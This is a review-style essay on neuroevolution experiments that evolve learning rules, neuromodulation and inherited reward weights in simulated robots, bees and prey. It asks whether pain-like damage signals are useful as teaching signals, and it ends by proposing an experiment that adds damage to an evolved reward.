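Stanley's robots lost what they had learned whenever the program cleared their activity. An agent can keep what it learns for longer if experience changes its connection weights, but then evolution has to supply a rule for changing the weights as well as the weights themselves.

In *Born to Learn*, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) review experiments of this kind and describe a network's final abilities as the joint result of its inherited instructions and its later experience. In most of these experiments, offspring inherit only the rule for changing weights, not the changes it produced during the parent's life. A memoryless agent with fixed weights has no use for pain as a learning signal. The question here is whether inheriting a rule for changing weights is enough to make pain useful in that way.

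### The Hebbian rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Researchers who evolve learning rules often use a more general version with four coefficients:

change in weight = rate × (A × pre × post + B × pre + C × post + D)

Here "pre" is the activity of the sending unit and "post" is the activity of the receiving unit. A multiplies the product of the two, which is Hebb's term. B multiplies pre alone, C multiplies post alone, and D changes the weight at every step regardless of either unit's activity. Selection sets all four, usually along with the learning rate.

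Take a connection with a weight of 0.5 from a red-light sensor to the unit that drives an agent forward. Let the rate be 0.1, A 0.8, B 0.2, C −0.4 and D −0.1. The agent sees a red light (pre = 1) while moving at half speed (post = 0.5):

change = 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1) = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

The weight rises to 0.53, so the next red light will push the agent forward a little harder. When both units are silent, only D has an effect and the weight falls by 0.01 per step, so three silent steps undo the change.

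This calculation does not depend on what happened after the agent moved towards the light. If red lights mark hot patches, the agent will burn itself and approach the next red light faster.

A plain Hebbian rule can produce avoidance if the agent already has an inherited response to damage. Suppose a heat sensor drives a "retreat" unit to its maximum of 1, and a red-light sensor also connects to that unit, with a weight of 0. With a rate of 0.2, an A of 1 and the other coefficients at 0, each burn under a red light adds 0.2 to the red-light connection's weight. After three burns, a red light alone activates the retreat unit at 0.6. If 0.5 is enough to turn the agent round, it never steps onto the fourth patch. *Born to Learn* cites a 1983 demonstration that a single neuron can learn such associations.

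That agent has a pain-like state with a teaching role, but the teaching depends on the heat signal. If an experimenter cut the heat sensor, the retreat unit would stay inactive and the second connection would stay at 0. The inherited reflex determines that the association will be with retreat, and the Hebbian rule only stores it.

Weights can change without any learning about good and bad. *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* (2003) points to earlier models in which plasticity served purposes other than learning.

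### Walking on a damaged leg without a damage signal

In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, Najarro and Risi (2020) separated plasticity from reward almost completely. Their agents inherited a learning rule for each connection, but the weights started each life at random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and the rules then changed them at every step. An evolution strategy adapted from Salimans and colleagues perturbed the rules' coefficients and used the agents' total scores to improve them, but no agent received its score, or any other reward, while it acted.

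One task was to drive a racing car round unfamiliar tracks using only the pixels on the screen. The best agent averaged 872 points over 100 drives, each starting with new random weights. The best agent with fixed weights, evolved in the same way, averaged 711.

In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk as far as it could in 1,000 steps. During evolution, the robots had either an intact body or a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested them with a damaged left front leg, which none of their ancestors had ever had:

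| Body | Present during evolution | Distance with changing weights | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

Fixed weights worked better than the evolved rules on bodies the robot had encountered during evolution, but they were nearly useless on the body with the new injury. The last row shows the best results from a single evolutionary run, and performance with the new injury varied greatly between sets of rules, some of which could not cope with it. Najarro and Risi leave the reasons for this variation to future work.

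The leg was also damaged from the first step, so the robot learned to walk with the damage rather than having to recover from an injury while walking. Other tests came closer to testing recovery. After the experimenters jammed all the robot's joints for 100 steps and then released them, the robot took about 50 steps to walk well again. When they set a third of its weights to zero, the rules rebuilt a working network within a few steps.

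The robot's 28 inputs described its position and movement, and none was a damage sensor. A damaged leg changes how the body moves, which changes the readings, and these drive the weights towards different values. Over many generations, selection had found coefficients for which those values usually produce walking. The standard of good walking is therefore built into the rules, so the robot needs no separate signal during its life that limping is worse than walking normally.

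The unusual readings could be called a damage signal, since they carry information about the damage, but that information is spread across the same inputs the robot needs for ordinary walking. No separate state overrides the robot's other goals or makes it avoid whatever caused the damage. If sharp stones had broken the leg, the robot would learn to walk on what was left of it and could then walk back onto the stones.

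These agents learn during their lives, since their experience changes their behaviour for as long as the episode lasts. Plasticity lets them learn how to use their bodies, which many injured animals also need to do, but pain plays no role in this learning.

The result also complicates Rolls's argument that genes save information by specifying goals instead of responses. Each of the walking robot's 12,288 connections had its own four coefficients and its own rate, so the robot inherited 61,440 numbers, five times as many as it would have needed for fixed weights. Later work suggests that most of these numbers are unnecessary. The thesis *Bio Inspired Approaches to Adaptive Artificial Agents* introduces Evolve & Merge, which gradually combines rules until orders of magnitude fewer remain, with no loss of performance.

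### Bees that learn from an empty flower

*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) describes experiments in which evolution could connect learning to reward. Each simulated bee made 100 descents over a field of blue and yellow flowers, and its fitness was the average amount of nectar it collected. Every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres, while a fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none. The program chose the better colour at random in each generation and swapped the two colours' nectar contents at some point in the middle of each bee's life, so no inherited colour preference could work for long.

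Each bee had 28 genes. Some set its starting weights, others set the coefficients of the Hebbian rule, and a few determined whether one part of the network could change only when another part was active. In every run that evolved learning, the weights that carried the bee's expectations about the two colours changed only when the reward input was active, and so only when the bee landed.

On landing, "post" in the rule equals the nectar received minus the nectar expected. "Pre" is −1, because the chosen colour has just vanished from view. One evolved bee had an A of −0.82, a B of 0.15, a C of 0.24 and a D of −0.04. Rates of about 0.8 were typical. If this bee expects 0.7 and finds an empty flower, "post" is −0.7:

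change = 0.8 × (−0.574 − 0.15 − 0.168 − 0.04) = −0.75

After one empty flower, the bee's expectation for that colour falls from 0.7 to about −0.05, and its weight for the other colour falls by about 0.17. A more exploratory bee from another run had a D of 0.25 and a C of 0.16, so the same empty flower would have raised its weight for the other colour by about 0.11 and made the bee more likely to try that colour.

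The amount of nectar is never negative here, but the learning signal is negative when the bee gets less than it expected, much like the temporal-difference error in reinforcement learning. An empty flower does no damage, so this negative signal is a teaching signal but not a pain-like state. The same rule could also handle harm. If a flower stung the first bee and the sting counted as a reward of −1, the bee's weight would drop from 0.7 to about −0.89, far below where an empty flower would leave it.

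Fast learning from bad outcomes also made the simulated bees avoid risk. Niv and colleagues tested them with one colour that always held 0.5 microlitres of nectar and another that held 1 microlitre half the time. The averages were equal, but the bees strongly preferred the reliable colour, even if their ancestors had never met an unreliable one. In an experiment that Niv and colleagues cite, real bumblebees made about 85% of their visits to the reliable flowers.

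The bee prefers the reliable colour because a single empty flower of the other colour drops its expectation for that colour nearly to zero. It then goes elsewhere and doesn't find out that the next flower is full. Niv and colleagues proved that this type of learner prefers the reliable option at any learning rate above zero, and more strongly at higher rates. A painful burn could likewise make an animal avoid a place that is usually safe, so that it never discovers its mistake.

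### Neurons that control learning

In an animal's brain, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can alter how readily connections change, an effect known as neuromodulation. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, gave their networks modulatory neurons with a similar job. The combined modulatory signal reaching a unit, m, multiplies every change the Hebbian rule would make to the connections coming into that unit:

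actual change = tanh(m / 2) × Hebbian change

The function tanh maps its input to a value between −1 and 1. In the red light example, the Hebbian change was 0.03. If m is 0, the weight does not change. If m is 2, the weight rises by 0.023, and if m is −2, it falls by the same amount. So if heat drives a modulatory neuron to −2, each burn makes the agent less inclined to approach red lights, which the plain rule could not do without a reflex to copy.

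Soltoggio and colleagues evolved networks to collect rewards in a maze. In the simple version, an agent went up a corridor, turned left or right, collected a reward, and returned home. One arm held a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.2. The agent made 100 trips, and the large reward moved to the other arm about halfway through. A harder version had two junctions, four end points and 200 trips. They ran evolution 50 times on each maze for networks with fixed weights, networks whose weights always changed, and networks in which modulatory neurons controlled the weights.

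Networks with changing weights did far better than those with fixed weights. Stanley found the opposite in the poison task, where a robot had to remember only one fact and could hold it in a single self-exciting unit. Modulation helped little in the simple maze but a great deal in the hard one, where modulated networks came close to the maximum of 195.2.

In a follow-up, evolution could delete neurons but not add any. Modulatory neurons died out in populations where they did not affect learning, but an average of about two survived where they did, so selection was evidently preserving them because they were useful.

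The experimenters then switched off modulation in successful networks, which was close to a removal test. The agents still walked straight along corridors and turned at junctions, and they crashed no more often than before. But most could turn only one way, and none could learn where the large reward was. They also did worse than networks that had evolved without modulation. The signal was thus very useful to networks that had come to rely on it, although other networks managed some learning without it.

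Crashes were the closest thing to harm in this experiment. Each one lowered an agent's score by 0.4 and sent it back to the start, but the agent's inputs signalled junctions, maze ends, home and the size of the reward, not crashes. The agents therefore inherited their avoidance of walls from ancestors that had crashed less, and used their modulatory neurons to learn about something that changed within a lifetime. A teaching signal for crashes would not have helped them, because walls never became safe.

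*Evolvability of Neuromodulated Learning for Robots* (Dürr, Mattiussi and colleagues, 2008) confirmed the benefit of modulation in a more realistic robot task. Its results also indicate that evolution needs some way to aim the modulatory connections at particular parts of a network. This would matter for a signal of harm, because if each burn altered every connection, an agent could forget how to walk while learning which places to avoid.

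### Learning only from punishment

In *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (2019), Yaman and colleagues gave an agent a reward signal of +1 after a desired action, −1 after an undesired one and 0 otherwise. Units were either on or off, so the two units joined by a connection could be in one of four states. For each of these states combined with +1 or −1, the inherited rule specified whether the connection's weight should rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, possible rules. The rules are simple enough that a person can read an evolved one and see exactly what it does.

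In the foraging task, an agent with random starting weights moved around a grid with 50 green items and 50 blue ones. In "summer" it had to collect green items and avoid blue ones, and in "winter" it had to do the reverse. The season changed every 5,000 steps. Fitness was the number of correct items minus the number of incorrect ones, averaged over the seasons.

Yaman and colleagues collected the ten best rules from each of 30 evolutionary runs. Of these 300 rules, 164 were the same apart from the learning rate, and this rule also performed best. It changes nothing after a reward. After a punishment, it does two things:

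- If both units were on, the connection between them gets weaker.
- If the sending unit was on and the receiving unit was off, the connection gets stronger.

Suppose it is winter and the agent turns left to take a green item. The connections from active hidden units to the "left" output each lose about 0.04, and those to "straight" and "right" each gain about 0.04. The program then rescales the weights so that they can't grow without limit. The agent becomes less likely to turn left in that situation, though the signal doesn't indicate which of the other moves is correct.

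The best agent with this rule scored about 50, compared with 67 for a hand-written program that knew the correct items from the start. Among the evolved rules that also changed weights after rewards, the best type had a median score of 28. A standard hand-written rule, which strengthened active connections after rewards and weakened them after punishments, scored 0.2.

The schedule of rewards probably explains why the best rule responded only to punishments, so the result does not show that pain is generally better than pleasure for learning. The agent received +1 for almost everything it did right, including walking straight ahead with nothing in view. A rule that responded to every reward would therefore keep changing the agent's weights after it had mastered the task, and could damage what it had learned. Punishments became rare as the agent improved, so a rule that responded only to them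 rarely changed the weights of a skilled agent. If rewards had been rare and punishments constant, the best rule might well have responded only to rewards.

Results from the second task support this caution. An agent had to catch ten prey and escape ten predators, and after 4,000 steps the two kinds swapped colours. The best evolved rules changed weights after rewards as well as punishments, and their learning rates were about ten times higher than in the foraging task, so each change was much larger. The best rule scored 31.9. A fixed-weight network that an optimiser had adjusted offline scored 41.9, but its score was not lowered by mistakes made while learning.

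If an experimenter held the signal at 0, these agents' weights would never change, and each agent would keep its initial random network for life. The −1 therefore serves as a teaching signal as fully as anything in artificial evolution does. When a predator or a wall triggers it, it also meets the definition of a pain-like state, because it leads the agent to avoid the cause later.

In other respects it is very unlike pain. It doesn't make the agent flee or stop eating, and affects behaviour only by changing weights. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms, by contrast, had a damage signal that halted them at once but produced no learning. Pain in animals both changes immediate behaviour and produces learning, but these simulations show that either effect can occur without the other.

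Yaman and colleagues also wrote the table that determined when an agent received the −1, so selection shaped how the agents used punishment but not what they were punished for. An agent received the −1 for stepping towards a predator, before it suffered any harm, and being caught did not trigger it. An animal has no such table and must produce its punishment signals with its own inherited circuits.

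### Why evolution often stops short of learning

Evolution often fails to produce learning even where it would be valuable. Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, describe learning to learn as highly deceptive, meaning that early steps that raise fitness lead away from the best solution. At first, an agent can score well more easily with a fixed habit that suits the task than with a half-formed ability to learn.

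In the simple maze, an agent that always turns left finds the large reward on about 50 trips and the small one on the other 50, for a total of 60. A good learner collects almost 99. An intermediate agent responds to reward in the wrong way, leaving an arm after a large reward and staying after a small one. It spends nearly all its trips in the wrong arm and collects only a little over 20. This agent may be one mutation away from being a good learner, but selection on fitness favours the one that always turns left.

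Niv and colleagues' bees got stuck in the same way in five of the ten runs. In all ten, fitness first jumped when the bees evolved a connection that stopped them from landing on bare ground. In the five runs that got past this stage, fitness jumped again when eight genes for the network's structure and its dependence on reward reached the right values almost together. Bees with the wrong values for one or two of these genes did no better than bees that could not learn. When both colours of flower were unreliable, no population evolved learning, even after thousands of generations.

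Risi, Hughes and Stanley proposed novelty search as a solution, the method Such and colleagues later used to solve a deceptive maze. An agent that responds to reward in the wrong way scores poorly, but novelty search can keep it because its behaviour is new. Risi, Hughes and Stanley found that novelty search discovered behaviours that fitness-based search missed and that could serve as stepping stones to learning. In an earlier paper, *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* (2009), Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues had reported that novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search in a T-shaped maze whose deceptiveness they could adjust.

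An evolved agent that learns nothing from damage might still have a use for a teaching signal. It may lack one only because its ancestors settled on a good habit before any of them could learn. The removal test cannot detect this potential use, since it applies only to states the agent already has.

The trap may also help explain why the populations in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) gained nothing from evolved learning rules in 200 generations. Niv and colleagues' populations had 500 generations and only 28 genes to optimize, yet half of them never learned which flowers to visit.

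## Simulated prey that inherit fear and learn from it

If animals have to produce their own punishment signals, selection must determine what triggers them. As Rolls argued, selection can do this without specifying behaviour. For example, an animal might inherit only a dislike of having predators nearby and learn which movements keep them away. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly changing an agent's internal reward function over generations. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that evolution may turn ordinary sensor readings into reinforcement signals that individuals generate for themselves. The agent never receives its fitness score, but it inherits a rough substitute to learn from.

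### An inherited standard of good and bad

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built an influential simulation of this kind. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two networks. An action network chose its moves, using inherited weights that changed as the agent learned. An evaluation network used the sensor readings to rate the current situation with a single number, and its weights stayed fixed throughout the agent's life. The agent became more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the number rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell.

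Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and published the code. In their version, both networks also receive the agent's own health, which has a maximum of 1 and drops by 0.1 when a carnivore bites. Whether the agent learns to avoid bites depends on its inherited weights. Take a simplified evaluation network:

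evaluation = closeness of food + weight × health

Suppose the agent steps towards a plant, raising the closeness of food from 0.8 to 1.0, but a carnivore bites it on the way and its health falls from 1.0 to 0.9. If the weight on health is 10, the evaluation falls from 10.8 to 10.0 and the agent learns not to make that move. If the weight is 1, the evaluation rises from 1.8 to 1.9 and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move and be bitten again. The drop in the first agent's evaluation is a pain-like state that drives learning. Because the agent learns only from changes in its evaluation, one whose health stays at 0.5 receives no further punishment for its injuries.

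Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested this with 4,000 runs of each kind, recording how long it took for the last agent to die, up to a limit of 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Random weights that never change | 905 |
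| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Inheritance added about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone, a difference too large to be chance in this many runs. But evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, so selection had probably achieved little in 2,000 steps. Some of the most interesting effects Ackley and Littman reported appeared only after more than three million steps.

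One of these was the Baldwin effect, in which ordinary selection gradually builds a learned behaviour into the inherited starting weights. For example, agents that once had to learn to approach plants might later do so from birth. Another was shielding, in which selection hardly acted on what agents would learn once their inherited action network worked well, so the learning part could become badly adapted. An evaluation network that rated bites as good might then persist because its agents already avoided carnivores by instinct. A teaching signal can therefore evolve because it is useful and then stop being useful as instinct takes over.

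### Networks that teach themselves

*Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, by Robinson and Bullinaria, describes a different approach that Nolfi and Parisi took in 1993. In their networks, one set of outputs moves the agent and a second set provides targets for the first. Both sets receive the same sensor readings. If the teaching output for "turn left" is 0.9 and the acting output is 0.4, the program adjusts the acting weights to bring the acting output closer to 0.9. Selection sets the teaching weights, which stay fixed during the agent's life.

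Nolfi and Parisi found that self-teaching networks collected more food than networks with fixed weights. Williams and Bounds objected the same year that a simpler network did better on a similar task without any self-teaching. In 1997 Nolfi and Parisi produced a more convincing result by placing each simulated robot in one of two environments that required different ways of searching. Robots with fixed weights had to compromise between the two, whereas self-teaching robots could adapt to the environment they were in and performed better.

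Robinson and Bullinaria's agents had to bury food in summer to survive winter, when no food appeared. When the agents could sense the season and their own energy, self-teaching made no significant difference. When they could sense only where the nearest food was, agents with fixed weights ate everything they found and survived about 410 days, while self-teaching agents survived about 450. The self-teaching agents buried food early in life and later switched to eating it. Agents that also inherited a separate learning rate for each weight could switch back and forth between burying and eating, and regularly reached the 5,000-day limit.

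These agents changed because their inherited weights set off a gradual drift that happened to fit the seasons, not because hunger or any other bad outcome taught them to. Such a drift can also go wrong if it continues for too long. Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag warn in *Robustness in the long run* that self-teaching robots can become unpredictable when they run for longer than the lifetimes in which they evolved.

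Le (2019), in *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to 20 agents that competed for food in a shared world. On the easier of two maps, the best self-taught agents ate about 40 more items than the best agents that evolved without learning. On the harder map, agents without learning ate nothing. An agent with fixed weights and no food in view has the same inputs at every step, so it keeps going straight or turning in a circle, and neither movement led to the food. Le suggests that self-teaching made some agents' movements more random, so a few reached the food by luck and passed on their weights.

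In *Evolving Self-Supervised Neural Networks* (2019), Le added poison. On all four maps, agents that both evolved and taught themselves gained more energy than agents that did only one. Self-teaching agents with random weights averaged close to zero, as expected if a random teaching network is no more likely to recommend food than poison.

Eating a poisonous item reduced an agent's energy by one unit, but the agents could sense only the position and colour of nearby items. Their teaching outputs were therefore the same whether or not they had just eaten poison. Any tendency to avoid poison must have come from ancestors that ate less of it, even if the agents learned to avoid it during their lifetimes. Agents that teach themselves can therefore benefit from lifetime learning without having any use for pain.

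### Feedback that the agent has to generate

In *Evolving autonomous learning in cognitive networks*, Sheneman and Hintze (2017) argue that no signal from the environment is inherently good or bad. Even food becomes a reward only because an evolved mechanism responds to it with positive feedback. They add that an animal would never stop eating or store food for later if eating always produced that feedback.

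Each agent was controlled by an evolved network of logic gates that had to generate its own feedback. The agent stood on a grid whose tiles had arrows pointing toward a goal, and it had four controls for moving forward, turning left, turning right and doing nothing. In each life, the program assigned these actions to the controls in one of 24 ways, and the agent had to find out which. Some gates could change their probabilities during life in response to positive or negative signals, which had to come from elsewhere in the network.

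Suppose an agent sees an arrow pointing left, uses control B, and then sees the arrow pointing straight ahead. Control B must have turned the agent left. An inherited circuit that responds to this change could send positive feedback, making the agent more likely to use B the next time an arrow points left.

Sheneman and Hintze ran evolution 300 times. In 244 runs, the final agents used the feedback gates and reached the goal an average of 5.33 times. In the other 56, they relied on a simple rule, such as repeating the last action if the arrow pointed ahead, and reached it 4.89 times. When the experimenters stopped the feedback gates from changing, performance fell sharply. As with the modulatory neurons in the maze experiments, the learning mechanism was very useful to agents that relied on it, but other agents did nearly as well without it.

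Wrong turns did not damage the agent, so the negative feedback here was not a pain-like state. But a damage sensor would need the same kind of evolved connection before an agent could learn from it.

### Four inherited numbers

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, which they have since revised, let prey and predators evolve their own rewards. Each animal inherited four weights, and the program calculated its reward at every step:

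reward = w_eat × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × closeness of the nearest prey + 0.1 × w_pred × closeness of the nearest predator

For a predator, "food eaten" means the number of prey it caught. Effort is the force of the animal's movement as a share of the maximum. Closeness is 0 when the animal sees nothing of that kind and 1 on contact. The weights could be positive or negative, and they mutated randomly from parent to offspring. All started close to 0, so the first prey had almost no preference for or against predators.

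Suppose a prey animal has a w_eat of 10 and a w_pred of −20. A predator at a closeness of 0.5 then gives it a reward of −1 per step, and ten such steps cancel the reward from one piece of food. If w_pred were +20, the same predator would give it +1 per step, and the animal would learn to seek out predators.

Offspring inherited these weights but none of their parents' behaviour. Each newborn started with a randomly initialised network, which PPO adjusted throughout its life to increase its total reward. The network received sensor readings of touch and nearby objects, along with the animal's speed and energy, but not the reward. A newborn with a strongly negative w_pred therefore did not flee from the first predator it met. The negative reward could only make it less likely to repeat whatever had brought the predator close. In the fish that Giske and colleagues evolved, by contrast, fear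 took control of behaviour immediately, but the fish did not learn from it.

A negative w_pred produces a pain-like state that the prey learn from. Kanagawa and Doya call the negative reward fear-like, but the simulation gives no evidence about whether the prey feel afraid.

Here too, an animal's fitness was the number of offspring it left, with no score from a programmer. Prey gained one unit of energy from each piece of food and used up energy by living and moving. They died when their energy fell below zero, and they could also die by chance, with a risk that rose with age and fell as energy increased. They generally needed 20 to 30 units to reproduce. A predator received 60% of the energy of any prey it ate, but needed 240 to 260 units to reproduce.

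Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation with five random seeds. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps and started with 150 prey and 10 predators. The prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators through 47 to 59. A prey generation lasted about 21,000 steps on average, which gave each animal a fair amount of time to learn.

### Fear of predators and attraction to other prey

All populations evolved a positive reward for eating. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, but in two of the five runs the dominant reward was positive. In both of those runs, the prey evolved a strong attraction to each other. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have replaced individual avoidance as a defence. The predators in these runs evolved almost no reward for seeing prey, perhaps because the prey approached them.

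Both strategies appeared in one run, where the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. In one lineage, most animals had a positive reward for predators and lived in larger groups. Animals in the other were more often alone and turned away more strongly when a predator came close. The second lineage became the larger between eight and nine million steps.

This is some evidence that fear was useful, but it is not a removal test. The lineages differed in both their response to predators and their attraction to other prey, and either difference could explain why one lineage grew. To isolate the effect of fear, someone would have to set w_pred to 0 in some newborns, leave their other weights unchanged and count their offspring.

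Kanagawa and Doya also varied the size of the predators' mouths, which determined how accurately a predator had to hit its prey. When the mouths were larger, prey evolved a more negative reward for seeing predators, a more positive reward for seeing other prey, and a smaller reward for eating. Only the relative sizes of the four reward weights matter, because doubling them all would leave the best behaviour unchanged. Fear of large-mouthed predators grew relative to the reward for food as well as in absolute terms. Reducing the food supply had little effect on fear, since it made life harder for predators too.

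More dangerous predators do not always produce more fear, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Kanagawa and Doya tested predators whose reward weights did not evolve and stayed near zero, so they never learned to hunt well. More prey evolved a negative reward for seeing these poor hunters than for seeing predators that evolved along with them. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that poor hunters are easier to avoid, and that skilled hunters may sometimes guide prey towards food while chasing them. The usefulness of fear therefore depends on both how dangerous the predator is and how well avoidance works.

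### Nobody learns from being eaten

A game-playing program can learn from thousands of lost lives because its weights persist after each loss, but an animal can't learn from being eaten. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that prey need an innate fear of predators.

Survivors can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose each meeting with a predator kills a prey animal 20% of the time and otherwise leaves it unharmed. Only about 11% of animals survive ten meetings, but a survivor that learned only from its own experience would conclude that predators are safe, because none of the ten had harmed it. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, too, prey that escaped lost only the energy they spent moving. Neither being caught nor escaping could teach an individual that predators were dangerous. But prey that approached predators could leave fewer offspring, so a lineage could evolve a fear that none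 of its members could have learned.

Prey that have lived on islands without predators provide a natural comparison. Kanagawa and Doya mention Darwin's observation that Galápagos finches, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of humans.

*Bishop Thesis Presentation* (Bishop, 2023), a student project, compared innate and learned fear in a model. Greater danger favoured innate fear, while frequent encounters favoured learning. As in the two-armed bandit, learning helps only if there are enough later chances to use the lesson. Bishop did not include learning from others. Such learning could weaken the case for inherited fear, since an animal can learn to fear a predator by seeing it eat a neighbour.

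None of this explains why prey should inherit fear as a reward rather than inherit flight itself. An inherited connection from a predator sensor to the motors would protect a newborn before it had learned anything. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could not evolve this connection, because the program gave every newborn a random network. Their results show the effects of selection when prey can inherit goals but not behaviour. Ackley and Littman's agents could inherit both goals and behaviour, and the Baldwin effect tended to turn their learned behaviour into instinct.

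Rolls's argument about economy is a reason to expect inherited goals in more complex animals. Each prey network had thousands of weights, but selection shaped its behaviour through only four numbers. A prey animal with a different body or in unfamiliar surroundings could use the same fear to learn a different way of escaping, though it would have to survive its first encounters while it learned.

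### Pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls to test whether prey would also evolve a fear of things that do not hunt them. Up to 500 agents with the same bodies as the prey lived among the pitfalls. Hitting a pitfall took 10 units of energy from an agent, as much as it gained from ten pieces of food. Prey typically held 10 to 20 units, so a collision could kill a hungry agent and take about half the energy of a well-fed one.

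The reward for seeing pitfalls became positive in all five runs in which the population survived, even though one would expect selection to make pitfalls unpleasant to look at.

Kanagawa and Doya explain that food appeared at random across the whole area, but agents ate less of it near the pitfalls, so it piled up there. An agent with a liking for pitfalls found more to eat, and it often survived the damage when it hit one. Ten extra pieces of food make up for one collision, so if feeding near a pitfall yields one extra piece every 100 steps, an agent benefits from going there as long as it collides less than once every 1,000 steps.

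Food was probably the more important factor. In the earlier version of the paper, more than 80% of the agents in the pitfall world died by crashing into pitfalls, while predators with medium-sized mouths ate only 1% of the prey in the comparison world. Even so, agents with a more positive reward for seeing pitfalls left more offspring, and pitfalls became attractive, because the places with pitfalls also had the most food.

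The reward formula had no term for damage, so the result is weak evidence against the usefulness of pain. The formula covered eating, effort, seeing other agents and seeing pitfalls. An agent that lost 10 units of energy in a collision received no negative reward for the loss, so it could not learn from it. If its reward for seeing pitfalls was positive, that part of its reward was highest on contact, when the closeness reached 1. The experiment tested whether agents would evolve a fear of the sight of pitfalls, which in this world was a sign of both food and danger.

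A pain signal could have separated the two. Suppose an agent can follow a risky route along the edge of a pitfall, with three pieces of food and one collision, or a careful route a little further out, with two pieces of food and no collision. Let w_eat be 10, let the other sources of reward be equal on both routes, and add a penalty for each unit of energy lost to damage:

| | Risky route | Careful route |
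|---|---|---|
| Energy gained or lost | 3 − 10 = −7 | +2 |
| Reward with no penalty for damage | 30 | 20 |
| Reward with a penalty of 2 per unit of damage | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 |

Without the penalty, the agent learns to take the risky route, even though it loses energy there. Any penalty above 1 per unit makes the careful route better. With such a penalty, the agent could keep its liking for places with pitfalls and still learn not to touch the pitfalls. A general fear of pitfalls would have kept it away from the food as well.

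### Adding damage to the reward

A direct test of pain would give the agents a fifth inherited weight, w_damage, for the energy they lose in a collision. Like the others, it would start close to 0 and could evolve in either direction. The experiment would also need agents that cannot learn, and these would have to inherit their network weights, since a random network that never changes would be no use to them. Four kinds of run would cover the possibilities:

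| Learning during life | What offspring inherit | Damage signal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reward weights, including w_damage | Part of the reward |
| Yes | Reward weights without w_damage | None |
| No | Network weights | An input to the network |
| No | Network weights | None |

In agents that don't learn, w_damage would have no effect, so their networks have to receive the damage signal as an input, as in Acerbi and Parisi's organisms. The learners' networks should not receive it directly, because the experiment then couldn't separate the signal's effect on learning from its effect as an alarm.

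Two features of the pitfall world would have to change for a damage signal to be of much use. A collision there takes all 10 units at once, so a signal would come too late to prevent any loss. If contact took 2 units per step instead, an agent could limit the loss by backing off quickly. Touch sensors already register contact, so a damage signal would add little if every pitfall were harmful. The world could therefore contain red and blue pitfalls, with each newborn vulnerable to only one colour, chosen at random. No inherited response to colour would then be reliable, and an agent could find out which pitfalls to avoid only by being damaged.

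Suppose an agent with no damage signal touches 20 harmful pitfalls in its life and stays on each for five steps, losing 200 units of energy. A fixed-weight agent that backs off after one step still touches all 20 but loses only 40 units. A learner that stays for five steps each time, but avoids the harmful colour after three collisions, loses 30. The learner would rarely touch harmful pitfalls as it got older, whereas the fixed-weight agent would keep touching them briefly throughout its life.

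After evolution, the experimenters could apply the removal test by setting w_damage to 0 in newborn learners and holding the damage input at 0 in fixed-weight agents. A drop in the learners' offspring would show that damage had been useful to them as a teaching signal, and a drop in the fixed-weight agents' offspring would show that it had been useful to them as an alarm. It would be surprising if w_damage stayed near 0 among the learners for hundreds of generations. In that case, the experimenters would first need to check whether the learners lived long enough after a collision to benefit from what they had learned.
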